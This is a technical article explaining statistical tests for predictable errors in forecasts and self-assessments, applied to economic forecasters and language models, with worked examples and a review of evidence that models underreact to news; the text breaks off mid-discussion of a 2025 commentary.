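# Testing language model forecasts and self-assessments for predictable errors

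## What makes a forecast error predictable

A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. It is predictable when the forecaster could have used information it already had to tell which way the forecast was likely to miss. Suppose a language model gives an event a 50% chance, then raises its forecast to 60% after strong news in the event's favour. If events like this one happen 70% of the time, the model moved in the right direction but only half as far as it should have. Someone who had noticed this pattern could have done better on average by adding ten points to the 60% forecasts, without learning anything new about the events, even though they couldn't have known how any single event would turn out.

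Economists have tested forecasts for predictable errors since the 1960s, mostly forecasts of growth, inflation and prices. Researchers now apply the same tests to language models that forecast events, prices or their own success at tasks.

### Errors, revisions and information

Write Y for the outcome. For a yes-or-no event, Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not; for a quantity such as next month's petrol price, Y is the number itself. Write Fₜ for the forecast at date t, and Iₜ for the information set, meaning everything the forecaster could have used at that date. E stands for an average over many cases, and a vertical bar means "among cases where". Then:

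- The forecast error is eₜ = Y − Fₜ, which is positive when the forecast was too low.
- The forecast revision is Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁, the new forecast minus the earlier forecast of the same event.
- Forecasts are unbiased if their errors average zero: E(eₜ) = 0.
- They are calibrated if events given a probability of p happen a fraction p of the time: E(eₜ | Fₜ = p) = 0 for every p.
- They are efficient if nothing in the information set predicts the error: E(eₜ | Iₜ) = 0.

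In the opening case, the revision is +0.10. Each error is +0.40 if the event happened and −0.60 if it did not. With a 70% success rate, the errors average 0.7 × 0.40 − 0.3 × 0.60 = +0.10, and this average is the predictable part. It has the same sign as the revision, which means the model underreacted; the opposite sign would have meant it overreacted.

Efficient forecasts are always calibrated, and calibrated forecasts are always unbiased, but the converses don't always hold. Suppose a model gives 60% to each of 200 events. It raised 100 of those forecasts from 50%, and 70 of those events happen. It lowered the other 100 from 70%, and 50 of those happen. In total, 120 of the 200 events happen, or 60%, so a calibration chart looks perfect. But the errors (outcome minus forecast) average +0.10 after upward revisions and −0.10 after downward ones, because the model revised too little in both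 directions.

The information set is the hardest of these to define. For a language model with a search tool, it plausibly includes the training data, the prompt and every page that a sensible search would have found. Testers tend to fall back on facts that the forecaster certainly had, and its own past forecasts are the clearest example. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, used the term weak efficiency for efficiency with respect to past forecasts alone. If forecasts are weakly efficient, revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. In forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, 50 of Nordhaus's 51 tests found a positive correlation. Failing such a test is enough to show inefficiency, since past forecasts belong to any larger information set too, but passing is much weaker evidence of efficiency.

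### Why the best forecast leaves nothing to predict

Suppose a forecaster pays a penalty equal to the square of each error. Given the information I, the expected penalty for a forecast f is

E[(Y − f)² | I] = Var(Y | I) + (E(Y | I) − f)².

Var(Y | I) is the uncertainty left after the forecaster has used everything in I, and no choice of f changes it. The other term is zero when f equals the conditional expectation E(Y | I), the average outcome across all cases with the same information. For a yes-or-no event, this is the event's probability given I. A forecaster who reports it has an average error of E(Y | I) − E(Y | I) = 0, whatever the information was. Conversely, if something in I predicted the error, adding the predicted error to the forecast would lower the penalty, so the original forecast was not the best one.

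In the opening case, the forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.22. A forecast of 70% would have had an expected penalty of 0.21, so almost all of the penalty was unavoidable. The difference of 0.01 is the square of the ten-point gap between the forecasts.

The result depends on the squared penalty. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, chose it largely because it is easy to work with, and noted that it penalizes large errors more than proportionately. If the penalty were just the size of the error, a forecaster who thought an event 70% likely would do best to report 100%, and would deliberately make predictable errors. So a test for efficiency assumes that the forecaster was trying to report an expectation.

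Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, turned this property of good forecasts into a hypothesis about markets. Muth considered a crop that farmers must plant before they know its price. In older "cobweb" theories, farmers expect last season's price to continue. After a high price they plant heavily, and the resulting glut pushes the price down. These theories therefore predict a low price exactly when farmers expect a high one. An outsider who noticed this could make money by speculating, farming or selling forecasts. Muth proposed instead that expectations match the prediction of the relevant economic theory, which is the expected price conditional on past events, and called such expectations rational.

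Muth's claim allows forecasts to be wrong and to differ between people. The paper includes a variant in which firms give the latest shock too much or too little weight, though Muth left open whether this happened in practice. Average expectations would also give the latest shock too little weight, in exactly the same way, if every firm were rational but some got the news one period late, so a group's average forecast can underreact to news even when each member responds rationally to the news they have.

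Muth also explained that rational forecasts would understate the changes that follow, as surveys had found expectations do. An outcome is a rational forecast plus a surprise, so outcomes vary more than rational forecasts do. It is still easy to mistake this pattern for bias. In general, anyone who sorts forecasts by what happened later will find apparent errors. For events that happened, every forecast below 100% was too low. This is not evidence of a fault, because the outcome was not in the information set.

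### Accuracy is a different matter

According to Metaculus, a large forecasting website, about 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve to No. A forecaster who knew only this and gave every question a 30% chance of resolving to Yes would make forecasts that are unbiased, calibrated and efficient given that information. The forecasts would have an expected squared error of 0.21 and would be useless for telling which questions are more likely to resolve to Yes.

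A well-informed forecaster might have information that justifies either 95% or 5% on each question, but cautiously report 90% or 10%. The expected squared error is 0.05, which is far better, but the errors are predictable: they average +0.05 after every 90% and −0.05 after every 10%. Removing them would lower the squared error to 0.0475, a gain too small to show on most scoreboards.

Correctable errors are sometimes larger. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined eight sets of business forecasts, one of which included 11 yearly forecasts of US consumer spending from 1953 to 1963. These followed the outcomes closely, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight-line fit explains) of 0.995. However, the forecasts averaged $287.6 billion, while the outcomes averaged $296.4 billion. This average shortfall made up 76% of the mean squared error, and another 12% arose because the forecasts varied slightly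 too much. A simple linear correction could remove both of these parts, but not the remaining 12%.

Spending grew steadily through the period, so almost any forecaster would have had a high R². The correction uses hindsight, and Mincer and Zarnowitz say it would improve later forecasts only if both the economy and the forecasting method stayed basically the same. Eleven data points are not many to establish that.

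They also use "efficient" in a narrower sense than the definition above, to mean that errors are uncorrelated with the forecasts themselves. They describe Muth's rational forecasts as ones that meet this condition and also use all available information.

### One event, or a series of events

A model that forecasts in January, February and March whether a bill will pass by June is making fixed-event forecasts, because the target stays the same while the forecast date changes. A model that forecasts inflation one month ahead, every month, changes the target but keeps the time between forecast and target fixed, which Mincer and Zarnowitz call a constant span. The terms can be confusing because Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, used "Fixed Horizon" for repeated forecasts of the same event. Later work, such as Clements (1997), *Evaluating the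 rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, calls these fixed-event forecasts.

Only fixed-event forecasts have revisions, because each new forecast is about the same event. If a model's one-month-ahead inflation forecasts run 2%, 3%, 4%, all three may have been right, because inflation may have risen. But if its forecasts for the June vote tend to climb steadily, on this bill and on many others, the model is adjusting too slowly. The rise from February to March was predictable, so the February forecast should already have included it. Nordhaus and Durlauf showed that a rational forecaster's successive forecasts of one event should fluctuate randomly, and examined about 1,200 adjustments to the forecasts of four major forecasters and their consensus between 1978 and 1982.

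People issue only a handful of forecasts for each event, which usually makes predictable errors hard to detect. Clements therefore considered pooling across events to get a more powerful test. This is less of a problem with language models, because a tester can ask for as many forecasts as the budget allows.

### Forecasting one's own score

A language model can also forecast its own score on a task. This forecast is a self-assessment, and the same definitions apply, with Y as the model's score. If a model gives itself an 80% chance of answering a question correctly and gets it wrong, the error is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. If it expects to solve 62 of 100 problems and solves 70, the error is +8. Overconfidence therefore shows up as negative errors and underconfidence as positive ones.

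Self-assessments have one practical advantage over forecasts of one-time events such as elections. A model can attempt the same question 50 times, so a tester can estimate its success rate directly instead of relying on a single right or wrong answer. The information set for a self-assessment is also stranger than for a forecast, because it arguably includes whatever the model would find by attempting the question.

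In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions close to the training data, the trained confidence tracked true accuracy. In other domains, it tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model's answers concentrated on one option. If that option is wrong, the model's confidence will be too high, and anyone who knows that the model gets the topic wrong can predict the error. Yax and colleagues conclude that such training may not teach models a general ability to detect their confident errors.

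### How good AI forecasters are in late 2026

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, AI forecasting programs ("bots") compete against a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 94% of samples.

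For an event that happens, the bot team's score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the professionals' probability. A score of −0.26 is equivalent to the bots forecasting 59.8% when the professionals forecast 60%. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was −20.03, equivalent to about 49% against 60%. Individual professionals still have some edge, since four of the ten beat every individual bot in summer 2026.

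The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, supports the same conclusion. ForecastBench is the institute's benchmark for comparing AI systems with superforecasters, who are people with exceptional forecasting records. The top system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this and adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has a financial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as a caveat.

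A tie in average score does not show whether either side's errors are predictable. The two sides could be making quite different correctable mistakes, or a model could be copying market prices. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding by the institute that forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A model that repeats the market price will have the market's predictable errors, and its score is little evidence of how it handles news.

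Averages over many topics can hide a consistent error in one of them. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, rates AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions, but writes that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year. One surprise at 5% isn't evidence of a predictable error, but misses in the same direction year after year look much more like one, although they probably share a cause and so should not be counted as independent failures.

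Metaculus' *FutureEval* overview reports that most winning bot makers adjust their models' probabilities afterwards to improve calibration, which is some indirect evidence that the raw forecasts contain correctable errors. But the bot makers Metaculus surveyed after the spring 2026 tournament disagreed about whether such adjustments help.

The tournaments cannot show whether bots over- or underreact to new information, because they mostly lack the data. In spring 2026 each question stayed open to bots for an hour and a half, and Metaculus scored the forecast that stood at the close. Its normal FutureEval tournaments do not require bots to update their forecasts, as Metaculus (2026) noted when announcing the summer round, although its smaller Market Pulse tournament does. If a bot forecasts only once, nobody can check whether it would have revised too little, for example by moving from 50%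 to 60% when it should have moved to 70%.

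## The tests and what each one detects

An efficient forecaster's errors are uncorrelated with everything the forecaster knew. In symbols, for any quantity g in the information set,

E(g × eₜ) = 0.

Nobody can try every possible g, so each standard test uses one, such as a constant, the forecast itself, an earlier error or a recent revision. On the same data, a model whose errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts but strongly correlated with its revisions will pass the test that uses the forecast and fail the one that uses the revision.

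Revisions to a forecast should also be unpredictable, so the expected next forecast should equal the current one. This is called the martingale property. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, connect it to errors by treating the outcome as one last forecast, of 0% or 100%. The error of the last real forecast is then the final revision, and the whole sequence is a martingale exactly when every forecast is calibrated given that forecast and the ones before it.

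All the tests are illustrated with the opening case and its mirror image. A model starts at 50% on every event. Half the time the news is good and the correct probability rises to 70%, and the other half the news is bad and it falls to 30%. The underreacting model moves only half as far as it should, to 60% or 40%. An overreacting model moves to 80% or 20% on the same news.

### The average error

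The simplest test is for bias. A tester collects n errors with average ē and standard deviation s, and computes

t = ē / (s/√n).

The null hypothesis is that E(e) = 0. With at least a few dozen independent errors, a t beyond about ±2 rejects it at the 5% level. A positive t means the forecasts were too low on average.

Errors on yes-or-no events are noisy, so the test can miss sizable average errors. For events with a probability near 50%, s is about 0.5, so with 100 events the average error must be about ten percentage points for t to reach 2.

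More importantly, errors in opposite directions cancel. The underreacting model's errors average +0.10 after good news and −0.10 after bad news, so they average zero overall. Both it and the overreacting model will pass this test however many events the tester collects.

Something like this seems to have happened with the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts, which earlier studies had generally found to be unbiased. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, split the forecasts by whether inflation was below the Bank's target when each forecast was made. Forecasts one and three quarters ahead tended to be too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above. Hindsight cannot explain this pattern, because the split does not depend on the later outcome.

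### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz fitted a straight line to outcomes and forecasts:

Y = α + βF + v,

where v is whatever the line leaves unexplained. The null hypothesis is that α = 0 and β = 1, and a tester checks both together with an F-test or a Wald test. Subtracting F from both sides gives

e = α + (β − 1)F + v,

so β differs from 1 exactly when the level of the forecast helps to predict the error. If β is above 1, the forecasts are too timid: the high ones should have been higher and the low ones lower. If β is below 1, they are too extreme.

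When the underreacting model forecasts 60%, events happen 70% of the time, and when it forecasts 40%, they happen 30% of the time. The line through these points has a slope of 2 and an intercept of −0.5, so the model fails the test. The overreacting model fails in the other direction, with a slope of 2/3 and an intercept of 1/6. In both cases, the fitted line also gives the corrected forecast. For example, the underreacting model's forecast of 0.6 becomes −0.5 + 2 × 0.6 = 0.7.

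The average error is α + (β − 1)E(F) = −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so the forecasts have no average bias even though the intercept is −0.5. The intercept measures bias only if β is 1, and in that case the regression reduces to the test of the average error. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore advise testing bias and slope separately once the joint test has failed.

The formula behind their split of the mean squared error, already used for the consumer-spending forecasts, is

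E(e²) = [E(e)]² + (1 − β)² Var(F) + (1 − R²) Var(Y).

The three terms are the bias (0 for the underreacting model), the wrong slope (0.01) and the part that a linear correction cannot remove (0.21).

One of Mincer and Zarnowitz's sets of forecasts has a similar mixture. It covers US business spending on plant and equipment for each year from 1953 to 1962. The forecasts averaged $32.0 billion and the outcomes averaged $32.6 billion, so there was little bias. But the slope was only 0.605, and this accounted for 44% of the mean squared error. The forecasts varied more than the outcomes, with a standard deviation of $5.2 billion against $3.8 billion. The fitted line would have changed a forecast of $40 billion to about $37.5 billion. The slope differs from 1 by more than twice its standard error, but with ten observations, I wouldn't put much weight on its exact value.

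A slope below 1 means that high forecasts are too high and low forecasts are too low, so the forecaster has, if anything, overreacted. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) runs this regression on inflation expectations and treats such a slope as underreaction, so the sign of the result is a safer guide than the label.

The regression is still a standard check on new kinds of forecaster. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), for example, applies the joint test to nine versions of large pretrained time-series models and eight conventional econometric models.

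The test's main weakness is that it uses only the level of the forecast, not the revisions that led to it. It therefore detects no error in the earlier model that gave 60% to 200 events, even though that model revised too little every time. Fitting a straight line can also miss a curved relationship, for instance if the forecasts are too extreme near 0% and 100% but not extreme enough in between.

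### Errors that follow earlier errors

If a model's inflation forecasts have been too low for the past year, a good forecaster should have noticed and raised them. To test for this, a tester regresses each error on an earlier one,

eₜ = a + ρeₜ₋ₖ + u,

where t is the date of the outcome and k is the gap between the two outcomes. The null hypothesis is that a = 0 and ρ = 0. A positive ρ means that mistakes persist, and a negative one means that the forecaster tends to overcorrect them.

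The gap k has to be long enough that the two forecast periods don't overlap. Suppose a model forecasts a price three months ahead at the end of every month. Its January forecast is for April and its February forecast is for May. Surprises in March and April affect both outcomes, and neither forecast could have allowed for them, so the two errors will tend to have the same sign even if both forecasts were as good as possible.

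If the price follows a random walk, meaning that each month's change is unpredictable and equally variable, the error is the sum of the three monthly changes after the forecast. Errors one month apart share two of these changes and have a correlation of 2/3. Errors two months apart share one and have a correlation of 1/3, and errors three months apart share none and are uncorrelated. For forecasts h periods ahead, errors k periods apart have a correlation of (h − k)/h for k up to h, and zero beyond that.

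The same limit holds without a random walk. When a forecaster makes a new forecast h periods ahead, the latest error it can know is from the forecast it made h periods ago. Efficiency therefore rules out correlation between errors h or more periods apart, but allows it between errors closer together. A tester who regresses each three-month-ahead error on the previous month's error will wrongly find inefficiency in an efficient forecaster.

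Overlap also affects the tests of the average error and the regression slope, because 120 overlapping errors contain much less information than 120 independent ones. In the random-walk case with a long series, the true standard error of the average is √h times what the simple formula gives. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, that factor is about 3.5, so an apparent t of 4 would fall to 1.2. The usual remedy is Newey–West standard errors, which allow for correlation between neighbouring errors. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* uses them with 12 lags for monthly data on annual inflation.

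Repeated forecasts of one event overlap even more, because they all share the same outcome. Asking a model about one election every day for a month gives 30 forecasts but only one outcome. In the running example, where a forecaster correctly moves from 50% to either 70% or 30%, the errors of the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.92.

The underreacting model passes this test if the events are unrelated, because its error on one event carries no information about the next. The test is more useful for a long series of forecasts of the same quantity. The tester also needs to check that the language model had access to the earlier outcomes through its prompt or search, because a model whose training ended in March cannot otherwise learn from an error revealed in June.

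### Revisions that follow earlier revisions

Nordhaus looked at revisions instead. Writing rₜ for the revision at date t, the regression is

rₜ = a + ρrₜ₋₁ + u,

and the null hypothesis is again that a = 0 and ρ = 0. A positive ρ means that upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, so the forecaster is moving too slowly. A negative ρ means that the forecaster tends to take back part of each revision.

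A simple model of a slow forecaster makes this more precise. Let Rₜ be the efficient forecast at date t, and suppose the forecaster gives weight λ to its old forecast and 1 − λ to the efficient one:

Fₜ = λFₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Rₜ.

The underreacting model has λ = 1/2, because 60% is halfway between 50% and 70%. Subtracting the same equation for the previous date gives

rₜ = λrₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)(Rₜ − Rₜ₋₁).

The change in the efficient forecast is unpredictable, so the regression recovers ρ = λ. If no more news arrives after the model has reached 60%, its next forecasts will be 65% and 67.5%, and both increases could be predicted from its earlier forecasts.

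This test needs many events and at least three forecasts of each, but it doesn't need outcomes. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), an AI research agent investigating whether a price would reach $188 in a particular week recorded probabilities of 98%, 58%, 47% and 45%. Slow updating would produce downward revisions like these, but the agent may instead have found new evidence against the price reaching $188 before each revision.

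Revisions can go in the same direction across several events even when every forecast is correct. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win unless a gaffe comes first. If ten weeks remain and each carries a 5% chance of a gaffe, the correct probability of a win starts at about 60% and rises slightly after every week without one. About 60% of such campaigns will show ten upward revisions in a row, and the rest will end in one large fall. If a sample happens to contain few gaffes, a perfect forecaster will seem to update too slowly.

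Wilkinson and Ferro object that a formal significance test needs further assumptions about a martingale's revisions, which average zero and are uncorrelated but can have very different sizes and distributions. For sequences of full probability distributions, they propose an alternative that avoids these assumptions.

Forecasters may also revise slowly for reasons other than misjudging the news. Nordhaus and Durlauf found that the pattern in economic forecasts could be explained by forecasters' dislike of large, rapid changes, which might look inconsistent. In that case, the published forecast is still inefficient, but the forecaster's private opinion may not be.

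A forecaster can pass a test for predictable revisions even if its forecasts are badly wrong. A model whose forecasts are always 20 percentage points too high makes the same revisions as one that reports the correct probability, as long as neither reaches 0% or 100%. The tester can detect this error only by comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

### Errors that follow revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko brought errors and revisions together in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2015). The error-on-revision regression is

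Y − Fₜ = a + b(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + u.

The null hypothesis for an individual forecaster is that b = 0. A positive b means underreaction and a negative b means overreaction.

The slow forecaster shows where the slope comes from. Start with Fₜ = λFₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)Rₜ and subtract (1 − λ)Fₜ from both sides. After rearranging,

(1 − λ)(Rₜ − Fₜ) = λ(Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁).

Divide by 1 − λ, then add the surprise Y − Rₜ to both sides:

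Y − Fₜ = [λ/(1 − λ)] × (Fₜ − Fₜ₋₁) + (Y − Rₜ).

The surprise is the error of an efficient forecast, so it is uncorrelated with the revision and acts as noise. The regression therefore estimates the slope b = λ/(1 − λ), from which a tester can compute the weight, λ = b/(1 + b).

The underreacting model's average error equals its revision, so the slope is 1 and λ is 1/2, the correct value. For the overreacting model, revisions of ±0.30 precede average errors of ∓0.10, so the slope is −1/3 and λ is −1/2. This negative weight on the old forecast means that the model moved 1.5 times as far as it should have, although it is odd as a description of psychology.

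Detecting even a slope of 1 takes a fair amount of data, because the outcome of a single event is mostly luck. In the example, a tester would need about 165 independent events to have an 80% chance of rejecting b = 0 at the 5% level. If another round of equally strong news arrived before the outcome, the tester could detect the same slowness from the correlation between revisions with just over 30 events. This illustrates Nordhaus's argument that repeated forecasts of the same event can give a more powerful test.

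When every forecast starts at 50%, as here, the revision is the forecast minus 0.5, so regressing the error on the revision gives the same information as the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression. When starting points differ, it can detect errors that the Mincer–Zarnowitz regression misses. For example, the error-on-revision slope is 1 for the 200 events whose forecasts all ended at 60%.

But the slope is an average, so it can hide opposite mistakes. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, examined 63,601 forecasts of companies' sales growth. They sorted the revisions into 100 groups by size and plotted each group's average error. The analysts had underreacted when they made small or moderate revisions and overreacted when they made very large ones. The slope of a straight line fitted to this S-shaped pattern would depend mostly on how many extreme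 revisions are in the sample.

Larsen-Hallock and colleagues explain the pattern with a forecaster who uses one fixed rule for all news. Extreme sales figures are usually temporary, so the best response to them is proportionally smaller. A rule that compromises between ordinary and extreme news will respond too weakly to ordinary news and too strongly to extreme news. Plotting the errors before reporting a slope seems worthwhile, particularly for language models, where large samples are easy to collect.

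Researchers have already used the regression with language models, starting with work such as *Surveying Generative AI's Economic Expectations* (Bybee, 2023). *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports negative slopes for Qwen3-32B, a model with downloadable weights. Coibion and Gorodnichenko interpreted positive slopes for forecasts averaged across many forecasters. Such averages can underreact even if no individual does, so a slope from an average forecast is not directly comparable to a slope from a single model.

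### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin's test applies only to probabilities. It is based on the idea that a forecaster that keeps changing its mind ought to be learning something, so it should become more certain on average.

They measure movement by adding up squared revisions, and uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

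E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)],

where p₀ and p_T are the first and last probabilities. If the period runs until the outcome is known, the last term is zero and expected movement is simply p₀(1 − p₀). It makes no difference whether the news arrives all at once or in a hundred small pieces.

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single step from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

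(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The right-hand side averages zero because the present probability p is already known and the expected value of q is p. Its average is positive when probabilities tend to drift back towards 50%, and negative when they tend to drift away from 50%.

The running example gives these averages, where the second step goes from the revised forecast to the outcome:

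| | Correct forecaster | Underreacting model | Overreacting model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Movement, first step | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Fall in uncertainty, first step | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Movement, second step | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Fall in uncertainty, second step | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Total movement | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Total fall in uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The underreacting model moves too little in total and the overreacting model moves too much, but both pass on the first step alone. Any revision from 50% passes the test, however unreasonable, because the factor 2p − 1 is zero at p = 0.5. A tester who starts every question at 50% and records only one update will therefore learn nothing from this test without the outcomes.

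To run the test, a tester calculates the excess movement for each of n steps, takes the average X and the standard deviation s, and computes

Z = √n × X / s.

Under the null hypothesis of rational updating, Z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. The approximation is poor if the data contain only tiny movements, so Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement across the dataset is at least 3. In the example, 14 resolved events would meet this rule of thumb, but reliably detecting the underreacting model would take about 165, the same as with the error-on-revision regression.

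The ratio of movement to the fall in uncertainty is also useful to report. It is 0.92 for the underreacting model and 1.24 for the overreacting one. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events and found a ratio of about 1.2, or 20% too much movement. They also found that the two quantities were nearly equal for prices on the betting exchange Betfair, after removing rapid changes that looked like trading noise. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the test, with a correction for noisy measurements of belief, to five language models, and also applies a related regression called the Martingale Score.

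A single path with a lot of movement is weak evidence of a predictable error. In another case from *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, an agent gave a 4% chance that someone would say "Leprechaun" in an episode of *President Curtis*. It then moved to 94% and 95%, and the answer was yes. Its total movement was 0.81, and its initial uncertainty was 0.038. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster's movement will reach p₀(1 − p₀)/δ with a probability of at most δ, so the chance of this much movement is at most just under 5%. But the agent may have found a good source. The example was also chosen for discussion, and a few paths like it are to be expected among hundreds of questions.

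The test does not identify the cause of a failure. Augenblick and Rabin show that overreaction to news and neglect of the starting probability can both produce too much movement, while underreaction and confirmation bias can both produce too little. The test also does not work for forecasts of quantities such as inflation unless the forecaster reports its uncertainty, since a two-point revision might be large for one country and trivial for another. Because the test depends on the level of the probability, it can miss a mistake tied to the direction of the last revision. For the 200 events at 60%, movement from the last forecast to the outcome averages 0.24, which equals the fall in uncertainty, so the test detects no error.

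### What each test needs and misses

The most extreme underreaction, ignoring the news entirely, passes every one of these tests because they only check whether a model is efficient given the information it used. A model that stays at 50% whatever the news has an average error of zero. Its forecasts and revisions don't vary, so no slope can be estimated. Its total movement is 0.25, the same as for the correct forecaster.

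A tester who kept a record of the news could catch it easily by using the news as g, because the errors would average +0.20 after good news and −0.20 after bad news. This takes more work, since somebody has to decide what counted as news and whether it was good or bad. The tester also needs to know whether the model had the information. If the model used a search tool, the logs can help distinguish a model that never found an article from one that read it and did not update.

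| Test | Needs outcomes? | Needs repeated forecasts of one event? | Needs a long series? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | Yes | No | No, but many independent errors | Errors that cancel, such as equal underreaction to good and bad news |
| Mincer–Zarnowitz regression | Yes | No | No, but many forecasts at different levels | Errors related to the revision but not to the level; curved patterns |
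| Serial correlation of errors | Yes | No | Yes, with gaps of at least h between errors | Mistakes that do not carry over from one target to the next |
| Correlation of revisions | No | Yes, at least three | No, if there are many events | Constant bias; revisions that are wrong but unpredictable |
| Error-on-revision regression | Yes | Yes, at least two | No, if there are many events | Opposite errors after small and large revisions; news the model ignored completely |
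| Movement test | No, but they help | Yes, at least two, or one and the outcome | No, but total movement of at least 3 | Any mistake in a revision from 50%; errors that cancel at a given probability |

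## The case that models underreact to news

The evidence that language models underreact comes from economic surveys, tests of Bayesian consistency, and forecasting questions on which models gave probabilities that looked too close to 50%. None of it comes from an error-on-revision regression on a model's own forecasts of events that later resolved. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5, date from 2025, so the evidence is also getting old. But several groups found signs of underreaction using quite different methods, and one of them improved its forecasts by correcting for it.

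### GPT-3.5 and the professional forecasters

Bybee randomly sampled 300 *Wall Street Journal* articles from each month between 1984 and 2021, then showed GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, one headline at a time and asked whether the news would increase or decrease a particular series, such as consumer prices or industrial production. The model answered "increase", "decrease" or "uncertain", and gave a confidence level, a magnitude and a short explanation. For example, after a 2001 headline about President Bush's tax cuts and tight budgets, it predicted higher consumer prices because tax cuts usually stimulate spending, but answered "uncertain" for unemployment.

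Bybee combined the answers for each period into a balance statistic:

B = (increases − decreases) / (increases + decreases).

A quarter with 80 increases and 40 decreases has a balance of +0.33, however many answers were "uncertain". For consumer prices, 86% of the answers were "uncertain", so only about 43 headlines in a typical month affected the balance.

The comparison was with the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs every quarter. Across 13 series, the balance had a correlation of only 0.07 with the level of the professionals' average forecasts, but 0.26 with their revisions (t = 4.93). The professionals therefore tended to raise their forecasts when GPT-3.5 read the headlines as pointing upwards. Bybee then dropped two government-spending series, for which this relationship did not hold, and ran a version of the error-on-revision regression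 on the other 11, with the balance in place of the revision:

Y − F(professionals) = a + bB + u.

The pooled correlation was 0.14 (t = 2.39), and nine of the 11 series had positive correlations. The professionals' revisions predicted their errors about equally well, with a correlation of 0.12 (t = 1.31), or 0.21 (t = 4.19) in pre-pandemic data.

Bybee concludes that the model's macroeconomic expectations show the underreaction commonly found in the professionals' forecasts. But the errors in this regression are the professionals', not the model's. A positive slope means that the professionals' forecasts were still too low after news that GPT-3.5 had classified as upward. If the professionals move only half as far as they should on good news, the slope will be positive as long as the model labels that news "increase", whether the model itself underreacts, overreacts or reads the news perfectly.

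To test GPT-3.5's own errors, Bybee would have needed a forecast to subtract from the outcome. The balance can't be used this way because it runs from −1 to +1, has no definite horizon and ignores the magnitudes that the model gave. GPT-3.5 also received each headline separately, without its previous answers, so it had no earlier forecast to stick to. The result is good evidence that the professionals underreacted to the kind of news that GPT-3.5 could recognise, but it provides very little evidence about whether GPT-3.5 itself underreacted.

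Even the evidence about the professionals depends on GPT-3.5 not having learned the outcomes in training. Bybee checked this and found that the balance was still correlated with the professionals' revisions in the five quarters after the training data ended, and that in the main sample it followed their revisions much more closely than it followed the outcomes. These results are reassuring, but five quarters are too few to repeat the error regression.

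The December 2023 version, *The Ghost in the Machine* (Bybee, 2023), argues that any information about the future would probably make the model's expectations more rational, and so work against the findings. I think the reverse is true for this regression, because a model that had memorized a rise in inflation would tend to answer "increase" in the quarters when the professionals' forecasts turned out too low.

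The December version reports the same regression results but puts more emphasis on using language models to imitate human beliefs. Bybee trained a cheaper model to predict GPT-3.5's answers and applied it to newspaper articles going back to 1900. Bybee also tried to isolate the irrational part of the answers by removing whatever a statistical forecast of the economy could explain. This comes closer to measuring the model's own errors, but it counts any useful information missing from the statistical forecast as irrational. The resulting "sentiment" measure tended to be high before low stock returns, which looks more like overreaction.

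Bybee was still revising the paper in 2025, when Chaudhry (2025), in *Bybee 2025 Discussion*, asked how the model forms its expectations. Chaudhry used a standard formula for combining a prior expectation m with a noisy signal s:

new expectation = θs + (1 − θ)m.

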